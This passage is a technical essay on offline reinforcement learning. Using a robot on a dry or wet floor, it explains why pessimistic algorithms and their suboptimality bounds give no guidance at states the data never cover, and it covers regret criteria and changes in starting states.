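# Why offline reinforcement learning guarantees are silent about states outside the data

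## Offline reinforcement learning, occupancy and pessimism

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. In its usual, online form, the agent repeatedly tries actions and observes the results, most often in a game or a simulator where mistakes do little harm. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try actions and must learn how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour.

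Researchers want offline reinforcement learning for settings where trial and error is dangerous or expensive. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of medicine, where the data are treatment histories with actions chosen by physicians, and nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, where people are part of the environment and no good simulator of them exists. But the agent can never test its guesses. A policy that outperforms the recorded behavior must differ from it, so the agent has to estimate what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

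### The decision problem, with a robot on a floor

The theory describes the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that nothing earlier than the current state affects those probabilities. An episode starts in a state drawn from the initial-state distribution, ρ. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020), each episode runs for a fixed number of steps, H, and every reward lies between 0 and 1. Other papers use episodes that never end and give each later reward slightly less weight.

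The running example is a robot that works for H = 10 steps on a floor that is either dry (state F) or wet (state X). At each step, the robot can "go" or "stop".

| State and action | Reward at that step | What follows | Uses in the data, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, go | 1 | robot stays on F | 1,000,000 |
| F, stop | 0.5 | robot stays on F | 100,000 |
| X, go | 0 | robot breaks and earns 0 for the rest of the episode | none |
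| X, stop | 0.5 | robot enters a safe end state that pays 0.5 at each remaining step | none |

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The return is the total reward over an episode. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards, and the Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. At step 1, the dry floor has value 10 under the policy that always goes and value 5 under the policy that always stops. Under the policy that always goes, the Q-value of "stop" there is 9.5, the return from one "stop" followed by nine "go"s. On the wet floor at step 1, "stop" has a Q-value of 5 and "go" has a Q-value of 0. The optimal policy goes on the dry floor and stops on the wet floor.

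The dataset is a list of transitions, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and the behaviour policy is whatever policy collected them. Here the dataset holds 1.1 million episodes, all on dry floor, and the behaviour policy goes ten times for every time it stops. Jin and colleagues allow the actions in the dataset to come from anywhere, even from an adversary, provided that the rewards and next states come from the same decision process in which the learned policy will later act. They call this condition compliance and regard it as a minimal assumption, though it does exclude data from a decision process other than the one the robot will act in.

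The occupancy of a policy, d^π, is the distribution that describes how often the policy visits each state-action pair. It depends on the policy, the dynamics and where episodes start. A robot that always goes has all of its occupancy on the pair (F, go) if it starts on F, and none there if it starts on X. The data distribution, μ, gives the probability of each state-action pair appearing in the dataset. In the example, it puts 10/11 on (F, go), 1/11 on (F, stop) and nothing on either action at X.

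Theorems in this field compare the learned policy with a comparator policy, which is often but not necessarily the optimal one. The suboptimality is the comparator's expected return minus the learned policy's, so a robot that learned always to stop on F would have a suboptimality of 5 against the optimal policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure how well the data match the comparator with single-policy concentrability, C*, the largest ratio of the comparator's occupancy to the data distribution. A value of 1 means that the comparator itself could have collected the data. With episodes starting on F and the optimal policy as comparator, C* in the example is 1 divided by 10/11, or 1.1. If the comparator were the policy that always stops, C* would be 11. If the comparator ever reaches a state-action pair that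 has zero probability under the data distribution, C* is infinite.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

Much of the offline literature concerns actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines an out-of-distribution action as one that the behaviour policy never takes in a particular state of the dataset. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) stresses that an action may be common in the dataset as a whole and still be unfamiliar in a particular state. If the robot also had a reverse gear that nobody ever used on dry floor, reversing on F would be an unfamiliar action in a familiar state. The wet floor is a new state, so both of the robot's ordinary actions are new there, however many times it has gone and stopped elsewhere.

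Unfamiliar actions can cause errors during training. Common algorithms learn Q-values by repeatedly setting the estimate for one step equal to the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The next state comes from the record, but the algorithm imagines taking the action that the policy under training would choose there, which the record may never show. A badly wrong Q-value for "reverse" on F would then feed into the estimates for earlier steps. By contrast, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out, these algorithms never evaluate the policy or the Q-function at a state outside the record, so a shift in states has no effect on training and shows up only when the policy is running.

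By then the policy may have made many mistakes. The tutorial gives the example of a policy that learns to copy optimal actions and errs with probability ε on states like those in the record. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can carry the policy into states where the error rate ε no longer applies, and it may keep erring until the episode ends. If the learner could also obtain the right actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound would grow only with Hε. For ten steps and a 1% error rate, ignoring constant factors, the first bound is one expected mistake and the second is a tenth of one.

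Mao and colleagues list four ways an agent can reach an unfamiliar state: it takes an unfamiliar action, the episode begins outside the dataset, chance in the dynamics leads somewhere new even after a familiar action in a familiar state, or something disturbs the agent, such as wind or a person getting in the way. Restricting the policy to familiar actions addresses only the first of these, and in practice it does not always prevent even that. On a simulated running task, they compared the states that several learned policies visit with the states in the dataset, and found that policies from two established offline methods tended to enter unfamiliar states of extremely low value. One of the methods was conservative Q-learning, which lowers the Q-values of unfamiliar actions.

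"Unfamiliar" can mean either uncovered or unseen, and the theory has to treat these separately. A state is covered if the data distribution gives it positive probability, and uncovered otherwise. A state is unseen if it does not occur in the dataset at hand. Mao and colleagues define out-of-distribution states as those absent from the dataset, so these states are unseen but may or may not be covered.

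Suppose the process that produced the robot's record had started one episode in ten million on wet floor. A record of 1.1 million episodes would then miss the wet floor about 90% of the time. X would be covered but unseen, and a long enough record would contain it. Statistical theory handles this case well. Rashidinejad and colleagues study it in contextual bandits, decision problems with many states but only one step. Their bound on suboptimality includes a term for "missing mass", the loss in states where the record never shows the best action. Up to constants and logarithms, that term is the number of states divided by the number of samples. It shrinks as data accumulate because, when C* is finite, the comparator can only rarely visit states that are rare in the data.

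In the running example, the probability of X is exactly zero because whoever collected the data only ran the robot on dry floor. X is therefore uncovered, and a dataset a thousand times as long, collected the same way, would still contain no wet floor. We can't tell from the dataset alone whether X has zero probability or was possible but never sampled, since wet floor is missing in both cases.

### Why plain estimates mislead, and what a penalty does

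The natural way to use a dataset is to estimate each action's reward by its average and pick the action with the highest estimate. Rashidinejad and colleagues show how this can fail even in a bandit, a problem with one state and one step, whose actions are called arms. The best arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Every other arm gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 0.25. Suppose the dataset contains many pulls of the best arm and only one pull of each of the others. With ten other arms, the chance that at least one of them gave 1 on its only pull is about 94%. Any arm that did has an estimated reward of 1, so the method picks one of these instead of the best arm.

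More data does not solve the problem in general. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any sample size of 500 or more, there is a bandit in which the best arm makes up at least 1/1.1 (about 91%) of the data distribution, yet the plain method has an expected loss of 0.3, or arbitrarily close to it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each average is unbiased, but choosing among them with the same data that produced them favours whichever estimate happens to err upwards. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation between the learned policy and the estimation error. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, connect it with the optimizer's curse, a term from decision analysis, and show that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. Underestimates matter little as long as one good option is not underestimated, but a single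 large overestimate of any option can cause that option to be chosen.

Buckman and colleagues go further and argue that the plain method will usually do about as badly on real problems as the worst case allows. They reason that bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and that most policies have highly uncertain values, so a policy whose estimated value is inflated by chance will probably be a bad one. These are plausible assumptions about real tasks rather than measurements, though many experiments with deep reinforcement learning do show overestimation.

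The standard fix is pessimism, which Buckman and colleagues summarize as "Behave as though the world was plausibly worse than you observed it to be." The algorithm subtracts a penalty, written Γ, from each estimate and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty grows as data get scarcer and, with high probability, is at least as large as the estimation error. In the bandit, Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty proportional to one over the square root of the number of pulls. With eleven arms and a 5% allowance for error in their formula, the penalty for an arm with one pull is about 1.74, which lowers the lucky arm's estimate from 1 to −0.74. If the best arm has 1,000 pulls, its penalty is about 0.06, which leaves it at 0.44, so the algorithm picks it over the lucky arm.

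The penalty reduces how much the data must cover. Without it, the guarantee needs data on every policy the algorithm might choose, because any of them might be overestimated. Jiang and Xie describe a demanding case, a decision process shaped like a tree, in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and ten steps, the tree has 1,024 paths, and even the best data distribution leaves some policy with a concentrability of at least 1,024. With the penalty, the data need to cover only the comparator, and Jin and colleagues prove a bound that adds up penalties only along the path of the optimal policy. The robot's data easily meet this requirement on the dry floor. They include at least 100,000 uses of each action at every step, so the penalties are tiny compared with the gap of 0.5 between the rewards, and a pessimistic algorithm learns to go.

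### Pessimism as a reason to expect caution

An algorithm that assigns lower value to whatever its data cover poorly seems likely to be careful when it meets something new. People who worry about the safety of advanced agents have good reason to want such an algorithm. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) calls cautious behaviour in novel situations a key challenge for reinforcement learning, since designers cannot foresee every situation or specify the safest behaviour in advance.

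Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give the most explicit argument that pessimism leads to caution. Their agent assigns a probability to each of a set of possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, say 95%, and follows the policy whose worst expected return among those models is highest. When it judges that a mentor (a human, or a policy already known to be safe) might do much better than this worst case, it may hand the decision over. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with arbitrarily high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind will never be the one to cause an event that has not happened before. This guarantee covers every event in a class fixed in advance, so the designers do not have to specify which events they fear.

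That guarantee is about novelty itself, but it applies to an unusual agent, one that keeps acting and learning for as long as it exists, can turn to the mentor, and must have the true world in its set of models. In the general case nobody can feasibly compute the agent's beliefs, which Cohen and Hutter acknowledge is a consequence of assuming so little.

The robot has a fixed dataset and cannot ask anyone for help. Mao and colleagues observe that typical offline algorithms do not train the policy at unfamiliar states, and they describe its behaviour there as uncontrolled. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) adds an explicit penalty on unfamiliar states and reports better results on several benchmarks than methods that consider only unfamiliar actions. This suggests that penalising unfamiliar actions does not fully address the problem of unfamiliar states. For ordinary offline algorithms, the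 formal argument for caution is the suboptimality theorem, which bounds a difference in expected return.

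## What a pessimistic algorithm chooses at a state with no data

The suboptimality theorem of Jin and colleagues adds up penalties only where the optimal policy goes. When every episode starts on dry floor, neither the optimal policy nor the learned one ever reaches wet floor, so the theorem holds whatever the robot would do there. But the algorithm still has to return a complete policy, which includes an action for X. We can work out that action by hand for a tabular algorithm, which estimates each state-action pair separately, without generalizing between states.

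### Three algorithms on the wet floor

Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse a method for contextual bandits called LCB, which ranks actions by a lower confidence bound. Suppose the robot's job lasts a single step and gives the reward in the table. For a state-action pair that appears in the dataset, the score is the average reward minus the penalty, as in the bandit with eleven arms. With a 5% allowance for error, the penalties on dry floor are about 0.10 for "go" and 0.32 for "stop". The scores are then 0.90 and 0.18, so the robot goes. For a pair that doesn't appear, the algorithm sets the average to 0 and the penalty to 1. The proof requires only that the penalty be at least as large as the error, which can't exceed 1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The dataset contains neither action on wet floor, so both score −1.

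The algorithm's last line returns an action with the highest score but doesn't specify which one when several tie. In practice, the choice depends on the software. NumPy, a numerical library for Python, returns the first maximum in the list, so if the programmer listed the actions alphabetically, the robot would go on wet floor.

An untried action scores −1, which isn't always the lowest score. The penalty for actions with data includes a constant of 2,000, chosen for the proof, and the penalty exceeds 1 until an action has about 10,000 uses. An action with 1,000 uses and an average reward of 0.5 would score about −2.7 and rank below an action that nobody has taken. A smaller constant would make this rarer. The −1 is a placeholder that keeps the proof valid and carries no information about the action.

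For full decision processes, Rashidinejad and colleagues' algorithm, VI-LCB, combines the same kind of penalty with value iteration, which repeatedly computes the value of each state from the estimated values of the states that may follow it, until the values settle. VI-LCB assumes episodes that never end, so the robot now runs forever, with each reward counting nine-tenths as much as the one before. The largest possible return is still 10, as it was with ten steps. VI-LCB splits the dataset into parts. It uses one part to choose a starting policy, which picks the action that appears most often in each state, and it sets every value to 0. In each later round, it uses a fresh part to score every action by its estimated reward, minus a penalty, plus nine-tenths of the estimated value of the next state.

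If an action has no data, the algorithm sets its reward to 0 and draws its next-state probabilities at random. On wet floor the next state can add at most 9 to the score, while the penalty is more than 440, so both actions score below −430. The two scores differ slightly because the random draws differ, so picking the higher one would amount to choosing between "go" and "stop" at random. But VI-LCB changes a state's value and action only when the new value is higher than the old one, which here is 0. The wet floor therefore keeps its starting action. That is the action with the higher count in the data, but both counts are zero, so the choice depends on how ties are broken. Rashidinejad and colleagues took this update rule from earlier work to reduce the amount of data the theorem needs for long tasks, not to handle unfamiliar states.

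In a state with a few hundred visits, the penalty still outweighs any possible return, so VI-LCB again keeps its starting action, which is now the action the behaviour policy took most often. VI-LCB therefore imitates the behaviour policy, which is a sensible fallback if the people who collected the data knew what they were doing. But if the dataset contained some wet-floor episodes, and "go" broke the robot in all of them, VI-LCB would start with "go" and keep it, because no action on wet floor could score above the initial value of 0.

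Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use episodes of fixed length, so their algorithm applies to the ten-step robot without changes. Their pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the last step. It gives an untried action a reward of 0 and treats every state as equally likely to come next. The robot's world has four states: dry floor, wet floor, broken, and the safe end state. At step 1, only the dry floor has a positive estimated value for the remaining steps, about 9, so the average over the four is 2.25. The penalty for an untried action is a constant times the number of steps times a logarithm. With a constant of 1 and a 5% allowance for error, the penalty is about 74 and the score is about −72. The algorithm replaces any negative score with 0, since no return can be lower. Both actions therefore score 0, and the algorithm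 may return either one or any mixture of them.

Yin and Wang describe this penalty as an "extremely negative view" of pairs without data, which makes the agent unlikely to choose them. This is true when the state has another action with data. On dry floor, an untried reverse gear would score 0 and "go" nearly 10, so the robot would not choose reverse. On wet floor, where no action has data, every action receives the same penalty, so the penalty does not affect the choice, however large it is.

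How the tie is broken changes the expected return by 5 if the episode starts on X at step 1, and has no effect if it starts on F. Neural networks seldom produce exact ties, so the choice usually depends on how the network extrapolates from states in the data. In their proof, Rashidinejad and colleagues use a missing-mass term to cover the case where the best action for a state never appears in the dataset. They write that there is "absolutely no basis" for the method to find that action.

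### Environments that produce the same data

No algorithm, however carefully its default values are chosen, could replace these ties with a reason to stop. An imaginary mirror floor helps to explain why. Its dry state is the same, but on wet floor "go" takes the robot to the safe end state and "stop" breaks it. Data collected only on dry floor has the same distribution on both floors, so any learning method will produce a robot with the same chance p of going on wet floor. If the robot starts on X at step 1, its expected return is 5(1 − p) on the real floor and 5p on the mirror floor. These add up to 5, so on at least one of the floors the robot earns 2.5 or less, while the best policy earns 5.

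The mirror floor example is absurd because we know from experience with floors that stopping on a slippery surface is usually safer than driving on. The dataset doesn't include that experience, so an algorithm that stopped for this reason would be relying on an assumption that somebody had added.

*Worst-Case Offline Reinforcement Learning with Arbitrary Data Support* (Miyaguchi, 2024) formalizes this argument by defining the worst-case value of a policy as its lowest expected return across the set of all environments that would generate datasets with exactly the same probabilities as the real one. Collecting more data in the same way can't shrink this set, so it represents the uncertainty that would remain even with an infinite dataset.

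Miyaguchi proves that any policy's worst-case value, a minimum over infinitely many environments, equals its ordinary value in one truncated environment, the same for every policy. In that environment, covered pairs keep their true rewards and dynamics. Every uncovered pair gives reward 0 and leads to an added absorbing state, which gives reward 0 forever and has no exit.

The truncated environment agrees with the real one on all covered pairs, so it would generate the same data and belongs to the set. The worst case therefore can't be better than the truncated environment. It can't be worse either, because all the environments in the set agree on the covered pairs, and outside them neither the reward nor any later return can fall below 0.

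At an uncovered state, every action gives a reward of 0 in the truncated environment and leads to a state worth 0. All actions therefore tie with a worst-case value of exactly 0, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards. The 0 that pessimistic value iteration assigns on wet floor is the correct worst-case value. The scores of −1 and −430 are lower than any possible value, but they are lower bounds on the same quantity, and the actions tie under each of them for the same reason.

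If all episodes started on X, every policy would have a worst-case value of 0. Miyaguchi measures a policy by how far its worst-case value falls short of the highest achievable one, so every policy would have a shortfall of 0. The robot that goes and breaks would meet this standard perfectly, and so would the robot that stops.

Worst-case value is a useful measure away from such states. Miyaguchi proves that his algorithm brings the shortfall below any chosen ε with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², without any assumption about what the data cover. If a policy stays within the covered pairs, its worst-case value equals its true value. If some optimal policy does so, then a policy that is nearly best by the worst-case measure is also nearly optimal in the ordinary sense, so the standard theory is a special case.

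The assumption he drops can fail for ordinary reasons. In one of his examples, the environment's dynamics may change from step to step, so if the recorded episodes are even slightly shorter than the task, no policy stays covered to the end. If a robot had data on only the first ten steps of an eleven-step job, a theorem that requires full coverage of a comparator would not apply to any part of the job. The worst-case measure gives no credit for the eleventh step but still ranks policies by the first ten.

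One of Miyaguchi's lemmas narrows the choice of actions, but only in states the data covers. At least one policy with the best possible worst-case value uses only actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes in those states, so an algorithm can ignore the other actions there and still achieve that value. In an uncovered state, the data contains no record of the behaviour policy's actions, and all actions remain permissible.

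The tie depends on both the rewards and the dynamics being unknown. Suppose the engineers wrote the reward function, so they know the reward for every action in every state, including X, but they don't know the dynamics there. The worst possible next state is then the same for all actions, so a worst-case agent would rank them by immediate reward alone. With the rewards in the table, it would stop on wet floor, since stopping gives 0.5 and going gives 0. If the engineers had instead given a reward of 1 for any forward movement, even one that ends in a breakage, it would go. Partial knowledge can break the tie, but not necessarily in favour of the safer action.

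### Regret as an alternative to worst-case value

Worst-case value doesn't distinguish between the actions on X, because the set of possible environments always includes one where nothing on wet floor earns reward, and every policy gets 0 there. Minimax regret, another criterion from decision theory, instead compares a policy in each environment with the best policy for that environment. The regret is the difference in return, and the criterion picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Every policy has zero regret in the environment where nothing earns reward, so that environment no longer affects the choice.

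Suppose a robot's whole return depends on a single choice on wet floor, whether to go or stop. One action is worth 10 and the other 0, but nobody knows which is which. Always going risks a regret of 10, and so does always stopping. Flipping a fair coin has an expected regret of 5 in either case, and any other probability would make the larger of the two expected regrets bigger. Minimax regret therefore gives a definite answer on X, while worst-case value does not.

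The regret criterion also distinguishes an action that is known to be terrible from one that is merely unknown. In the earlier record where "go" on wet floor broke the robot every time, "go" and the untried "stop" both have a worst-case value of 0, so an algorithm that maximises worst-case value has no reason to prefer stopping. Under the regret criterion, the robot should stop, as most people would surely say, because stopping can't turn out worse than going, while going could forfeit as much as 10.

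Where nothing is known, though, the criterion leads to a random choice, which is far from cautious. On the real floor, a coin flip at X would break half of the robots. The worst-case regret of a random choice also grows with the number of options, and with ten equally unknown actions it is nine tenths of the maximum. Longer sequences have a similar effect. Suppose each choice on wet floor leads to another unrecorded state, and the robot earns 1 per step only while all its choices have been right. With two actions, its chance of still being on the right path halves at each step, so its expected total over ten steps is about 1, out of a possible 10. If nothing indicates which path is right, no policy can guarantee a regret below about 9.

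Rashidinejad and colleagues use regret themselves when they prove that no method can learn faster than a certain rate. They look for the problem on which a given method falls furthest short of the best action, but only among problems in which the data distribution gives the best action at least a minimum probability. In a bandit, this means an arm with no chance of appearing in the data can't be the best arm. In a contextual bandit, it excludes any problem in which episodes start in a state without data. The coverage assumption therefore rules out the comparison that would favour a coin flip on wet floor.

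### What the bounds charge for leaving the data

A bound can still be proved for a dataset with gaps if it includes a term for the comparator's visits to state-action pairs the data don't cover. Yin and Wang prove one without any assumption about the behaviour policy. They build an augmented decision process, much like Miyaguchi's truncated one, in which any pair with a count of zero gives zero reward and leads to an absorbing state. Because this defines what happens after an untried action, no uncertainty about it remains, and this version of their algorithm drops the penalty for such pairs. Both actions at X still score 0.

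Miyaguchi truncates at pairs that have zero probability, while Yin and Wang truncate at pairs that are missing from the dataset. Yin and Wang's theorem requires enough episodes that, with high probability, every covered pair appears at least once, so the absorbing state then stands only for uncovered pairs.

Yin and Wang's bound on suboptimality has a part that shrinks as episodes accumulate and a part that doesn't. The constant part is the sum, from step 2 to step H + 1, of the probability that the comparator is already in the absorbing state. If a comparator has a 20% chance of taking an uncovered action at step 8 of 10, it is in the absorbing state with probability 0.2 at steps 9, 10 and 11, and the term is 0.6. This is the expected loss from a 20% chance of losing the full reward at steps 8, 9 and 10. The term can't exceed H, and it is 0 when the data cover the comparator. Yin and Wang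 illustrate the need for it with a clumsy doctor who gives every patient the same treatment. However many patients the doctor sees, no one could learn from the records whether another treatment would have worked better.

Earlier bounds had a larger error term for the same gap. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, Liu, Swaminathan and colleagues (2020) estimate the probability of each state-action pair under the data distribution and assign a value of 0 to any pair below a threshold. Their proof also adds an action to every state that leads to an absorbing state. They compare the learned policy with any policy that spends at most a fraction ε of its time on pairs below the threshold. Their bound includes a constant term equal to ε times the largest possible return, divided by one minus the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, this term is 100ε.

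Suppose a comparator leaves the data at the first step in one episode out of ten and never comes back. The constant term in Liu and colleagues' bound is then 10, the most any policy could lose, so the bound is uninformative. With ten steps, Yin and Wang's term is 1. Yin and Wang report the same kind of excess in the bound for MOReL, a method by Kidambi and colleagues (2020) that learns a model of the environment and adds a halting state for unfamiliar pairs. They also calculate that the bound of Jin and colleagues can carry a constant on the order of H², or 100 for ten steps, if some pair is missing at every step. These differences come from the proofs, so a looser bound doesn't mean that the algorithm performs worse.

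Yin and Wang call their term the "must-suffer" gap, which exaggerates only slightly. If all episodes started on X, the term would be 10. The robot could really lose at most 5 there, because the best policy on the real wet floor earns only 5. But the dataset can't exclude an environment like the one above, where only one unmarked path gives reward and no policy is guaranteed to lose less than about 9.

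None of these terms depends on what the learned policy does after it leaves the data, so the bound is the same for the robot that breaks and the robot that stops. The terms combine how often the comparator reaches states outside the data with the largest possible loss over the rest of the episode.

Liu and colleagues present two algorithms, one of which improves its policy by maximising the average estimated value over the states in the dataset. A state outside the dataset doesn't enter that average, so this step doesn't constrain the action there, although a restricted class of policies might. They also note that if the threshold is so high that hardly any state-action pair passes, the algorithm stays at its initialisation. This is what VI-LCB does on wet floor, but across the whole problem.

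### Staying inside the data

The same constructions do strongly discourage an agent from entering uncovered states. Suppose the robot had a third action on dry floor, a shortcut that the records show ending on wet floor, where the operators always stopped recording. A pessimistic algorithm would assign the wet floor a value of 0 and avoid the shortcut. This depends on lowering the value estimates of poorly covered states as well as poorly covered actions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a combination lock, in which every action along a path is fairly likely in its own state, but the chance of reaching the end shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Methods that check only whether an action is common in its state will rely on the few records at the end of the path.

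Liu and colleagues added a filter on rare states to BCQ, an existing method that already avoids rare actions, and tested the combination on three simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the score rose from 54.5 to 75.2 on a hopping task and from 53.1 to 68.1 on a walking task, but fell from 40.7 to 38.4 on a running task. They also changed another part of the training method, so the filter may not explain the whole difference, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept.

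Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the tendency to stay inside the data a survival instinct. They trained offline algorithms on benchmark datasets after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Many of the resulting policies still did well, sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. On a hopping task, they kept the robot upright for longer than the policy that had collected the data. To explain this, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the given reward while staying within the covered pairs. They show that the result applies to VI-LCB, both algorithms of Liu and colleagues, and MOReL. If recordings stop whenever something goes wrong, staying inside the data keeps the agent out of trouble, whatever the rewards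 are. They warn that a dataset biased in some other direction could lead an algorithm to unwanted behaviour, even with the right rewards.

This incentive works only while the agent can still stay within the data. Li and colleagues assume that the data cover an optimal policy, so at least one policy can meet the constraint. A robot on the wet floor has already violated the constraint, and no action can undo that. Even returning to dry floor would earn it no credit, because the worst-case calculation assumes that every untried action leads to the absorbing state.

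## When episodes start in different states

A robot can end up on a wet floor without having made a mistake, because somebody switched it on there. The rewards and dynamics are then the same as in training, and only the initial-state distribution has changed, from ρ to ρ′. Offline theory allows for this. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that the starting states in the dataset may differ from those at test time. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the goal as a near-optimal value under a test distribution that the learner doesn't know in advance. Both define C* relative to that test distribution. Neither VI-LCB nor PEVI, the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues, takes ρ as an input, so new starting states don't change the learned policy, but they do change what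 anyone can prove about it.

PEVI's theorem limits the suboptimality to twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. For the robot, we can set the penalty for a state-action pair with N uses at a given step to 10√(10/N), capped at 10 because the estimated and true returns both lie between 0 and 10. As in the bandit, the penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, and the 10 under the root is a generous allowance for the chance of error. On dry floor, "go" has a million uses at each step, so each penalty is about 0.032. Over ten steps, this gives a bound of 0.63, while the robot's actual loss from a dry start is zero.

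### Familiar starts in new proportions

Suppose ρ′ only changes the proportions among starts that ρ already allowed. Let the loss L(s) be the optimal policy's expected return from start state s minus the learned policy's. The average loss under ρ′ is the sum of ρ′(s)L(s), which equals the sum of [ρ′(s)/ρ(s)] · ρ(s)L(s). Because L(s) is never negative, replacing every ratio with the largest one, κ = max ρ′(s)/ρ(s), cannot decrease the sum. The average loss under ρ′ is therefore at most κ times the average loss under ρ, and κ times any bound on the average loss under ρ is a bound under ρ′.

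L(s) can't be negative because a single policy can be optimal from every state, a classical result that Rashidinejad and colleagues recall. With a weaker comparator, L(s) can be negative and the argument fails. Suppose the learned policy does 5 worse than the comparator from one start and 5 better from another, and the two starts are equally likely. The average loss is 0, so κ times the average is also 0, but if every episode now begins in the first state, the loss is 5.

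Even with the optimal comparator, κ can make a good bound useless. If a state goes from 1% of starts to 20%, κ is at least 20, and a bound of 0.63 becomes at least 12.6 on a task where no policy can lose more than 10. Multiplying by κ gives a looser bound than necessary because it ignores that limit. The rare state made up 1% of the old starts, so even a loss of 10 there accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.63. The remaining 0.53 comes from the other states, whose share falls from 99% to 80%, so their contribution shrinks to 0.43. The new average loss is therefore at most 0.2 × 10 + 0.43, or about 2.4.

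PEVI's theorem gives a separate bound for each start state, which allows a more direct calculation. Suppose the robot's record also included episodes on dusty floor, about 1% of the total, with 10,000 uses of "go" there at each step. The bound for a dusty start would be 6.3, ten times the bound for a dry one. If 1% of episodes start on dusty floor, the average bound is 0.69, and if 20% do, it is 1.8. Multiplying 0.69 by κ would have given 13.8 for the 20% case.

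Recalculating the bound for the new starting states can give a looser result than multiplying the old bound by κ. Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound for one-step problems is, up to constants and logarithms, √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, where S is the number of states and N is now the size of the whole dataset. When an expert collected the data, C* is 1 and the bound is S/N, which is 0.0001 with 100 states and a million samples. If one state then becomes 20 times as common among the starts, C* rises to 20 and the recalculated bound is about 0.044. Multiplying the old bound by κ, which is also 20, gives 0.002. Both bounds apply to the same policy, so we can use the smaller.

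More data would help here. Li, Shi and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to a slightly reduced version of C*, and that no method can do better apart from logarithmic factors. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) uses a mismatch in starting states to build a hard case for proving this kind of limit. Every test episode begins in one particular state, but few of the recorded ones do, and the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random. With 100 states and the paper's constant C set to 5, one recorded episode in 500 starts in the right state, and one in 1,000 starts there with the better action, so it takes 1,000 recorded episodes on average to get one example of that action in that starting state.

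### Starts that the data show only in mid-episode

If ρ gives a state zero probability and ρ′ doesn't, κ is infinite, but the data may still contain the state because episodes can pass through it later. Suppose every recorded episode began in a charging bay, where the robot can only drive out onto dry floor, and new episodes begin on that floor. Then κ is infinite, although the data already contains the new starting states.

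C* reflects this once we recalculate it with the comparator's new occupancy. Suppose the task never ends and the discount factor is 0.9. The behaviour policy then has a tenth of its occupancy in the bay and nine-tenths on the floor. "Go" accounts for ten-elevenths of the floor's share, or 0.82 of the total. If the optimal policy starts in the bay, 0.9 of its occupancy is on (F, go), and C* is 1.1. If it starts on the floor, all of its occupancy is on (F, go), and C* is 1.22. The new starts barely weaken the guarantee, even though κ is infinite.

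The data has to cover the comparator's whole path from the new start, not just the start state. If the operators had occasionally driven onto wet floor and stopped, but always ended the recording there, the data would cover stopping on X but not the safe end state that follows. C* would still be infinite for episodes that start on X.

Theorems for episodes of fixed length usually also depend on the step at which the data show a state. Jin and colleagues, and Li, Shi and colleagues in their fixed-length results, allow the rewards and dynamics to differ at each step. PEVI therefore keeps a separate count for each step. A state that appears in the record only at step 5 has a count of zero at step 1, however often it appears. The charging-bay record has a million uses of "go" on dry floor at each of steps 2 to 10 and none at step 1. For an episode that starts on the floor, the penalty is 10 at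 step 1 and 0.032 at each of the nine later steps, so the bound is 2 × (10 + 9 × 0.032), or about 20.6.

The robot can't actually lose nearly that much. With no data for step 1, PEVI may choose "stop" in that step, which loses 0.5, but it chooses "go" from step 2 onwards. The bound is so large because the theorem must also hold for worlds where dry floor behaves differently during the first step, perhaps because the motors are cold. If we assume that the dynamics never change, we can pool the counts across steps, which gives "go" nine million uses and lowers the bound to about 0.2. This assumption is reasonable for most floors, but it has to come from knowledge of the floor, since the data contain no first steps on dry floor.

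### Starts that no data cover

Pooling doesn't help on wet floor because every count is zero. Let ε be the share of new episodes that start on X, with the rest starting on F. For any ε above zero, the optimal policy gives positive occupancy to (X, stop), which has zero probability under the data distribution, so C* is infinite.

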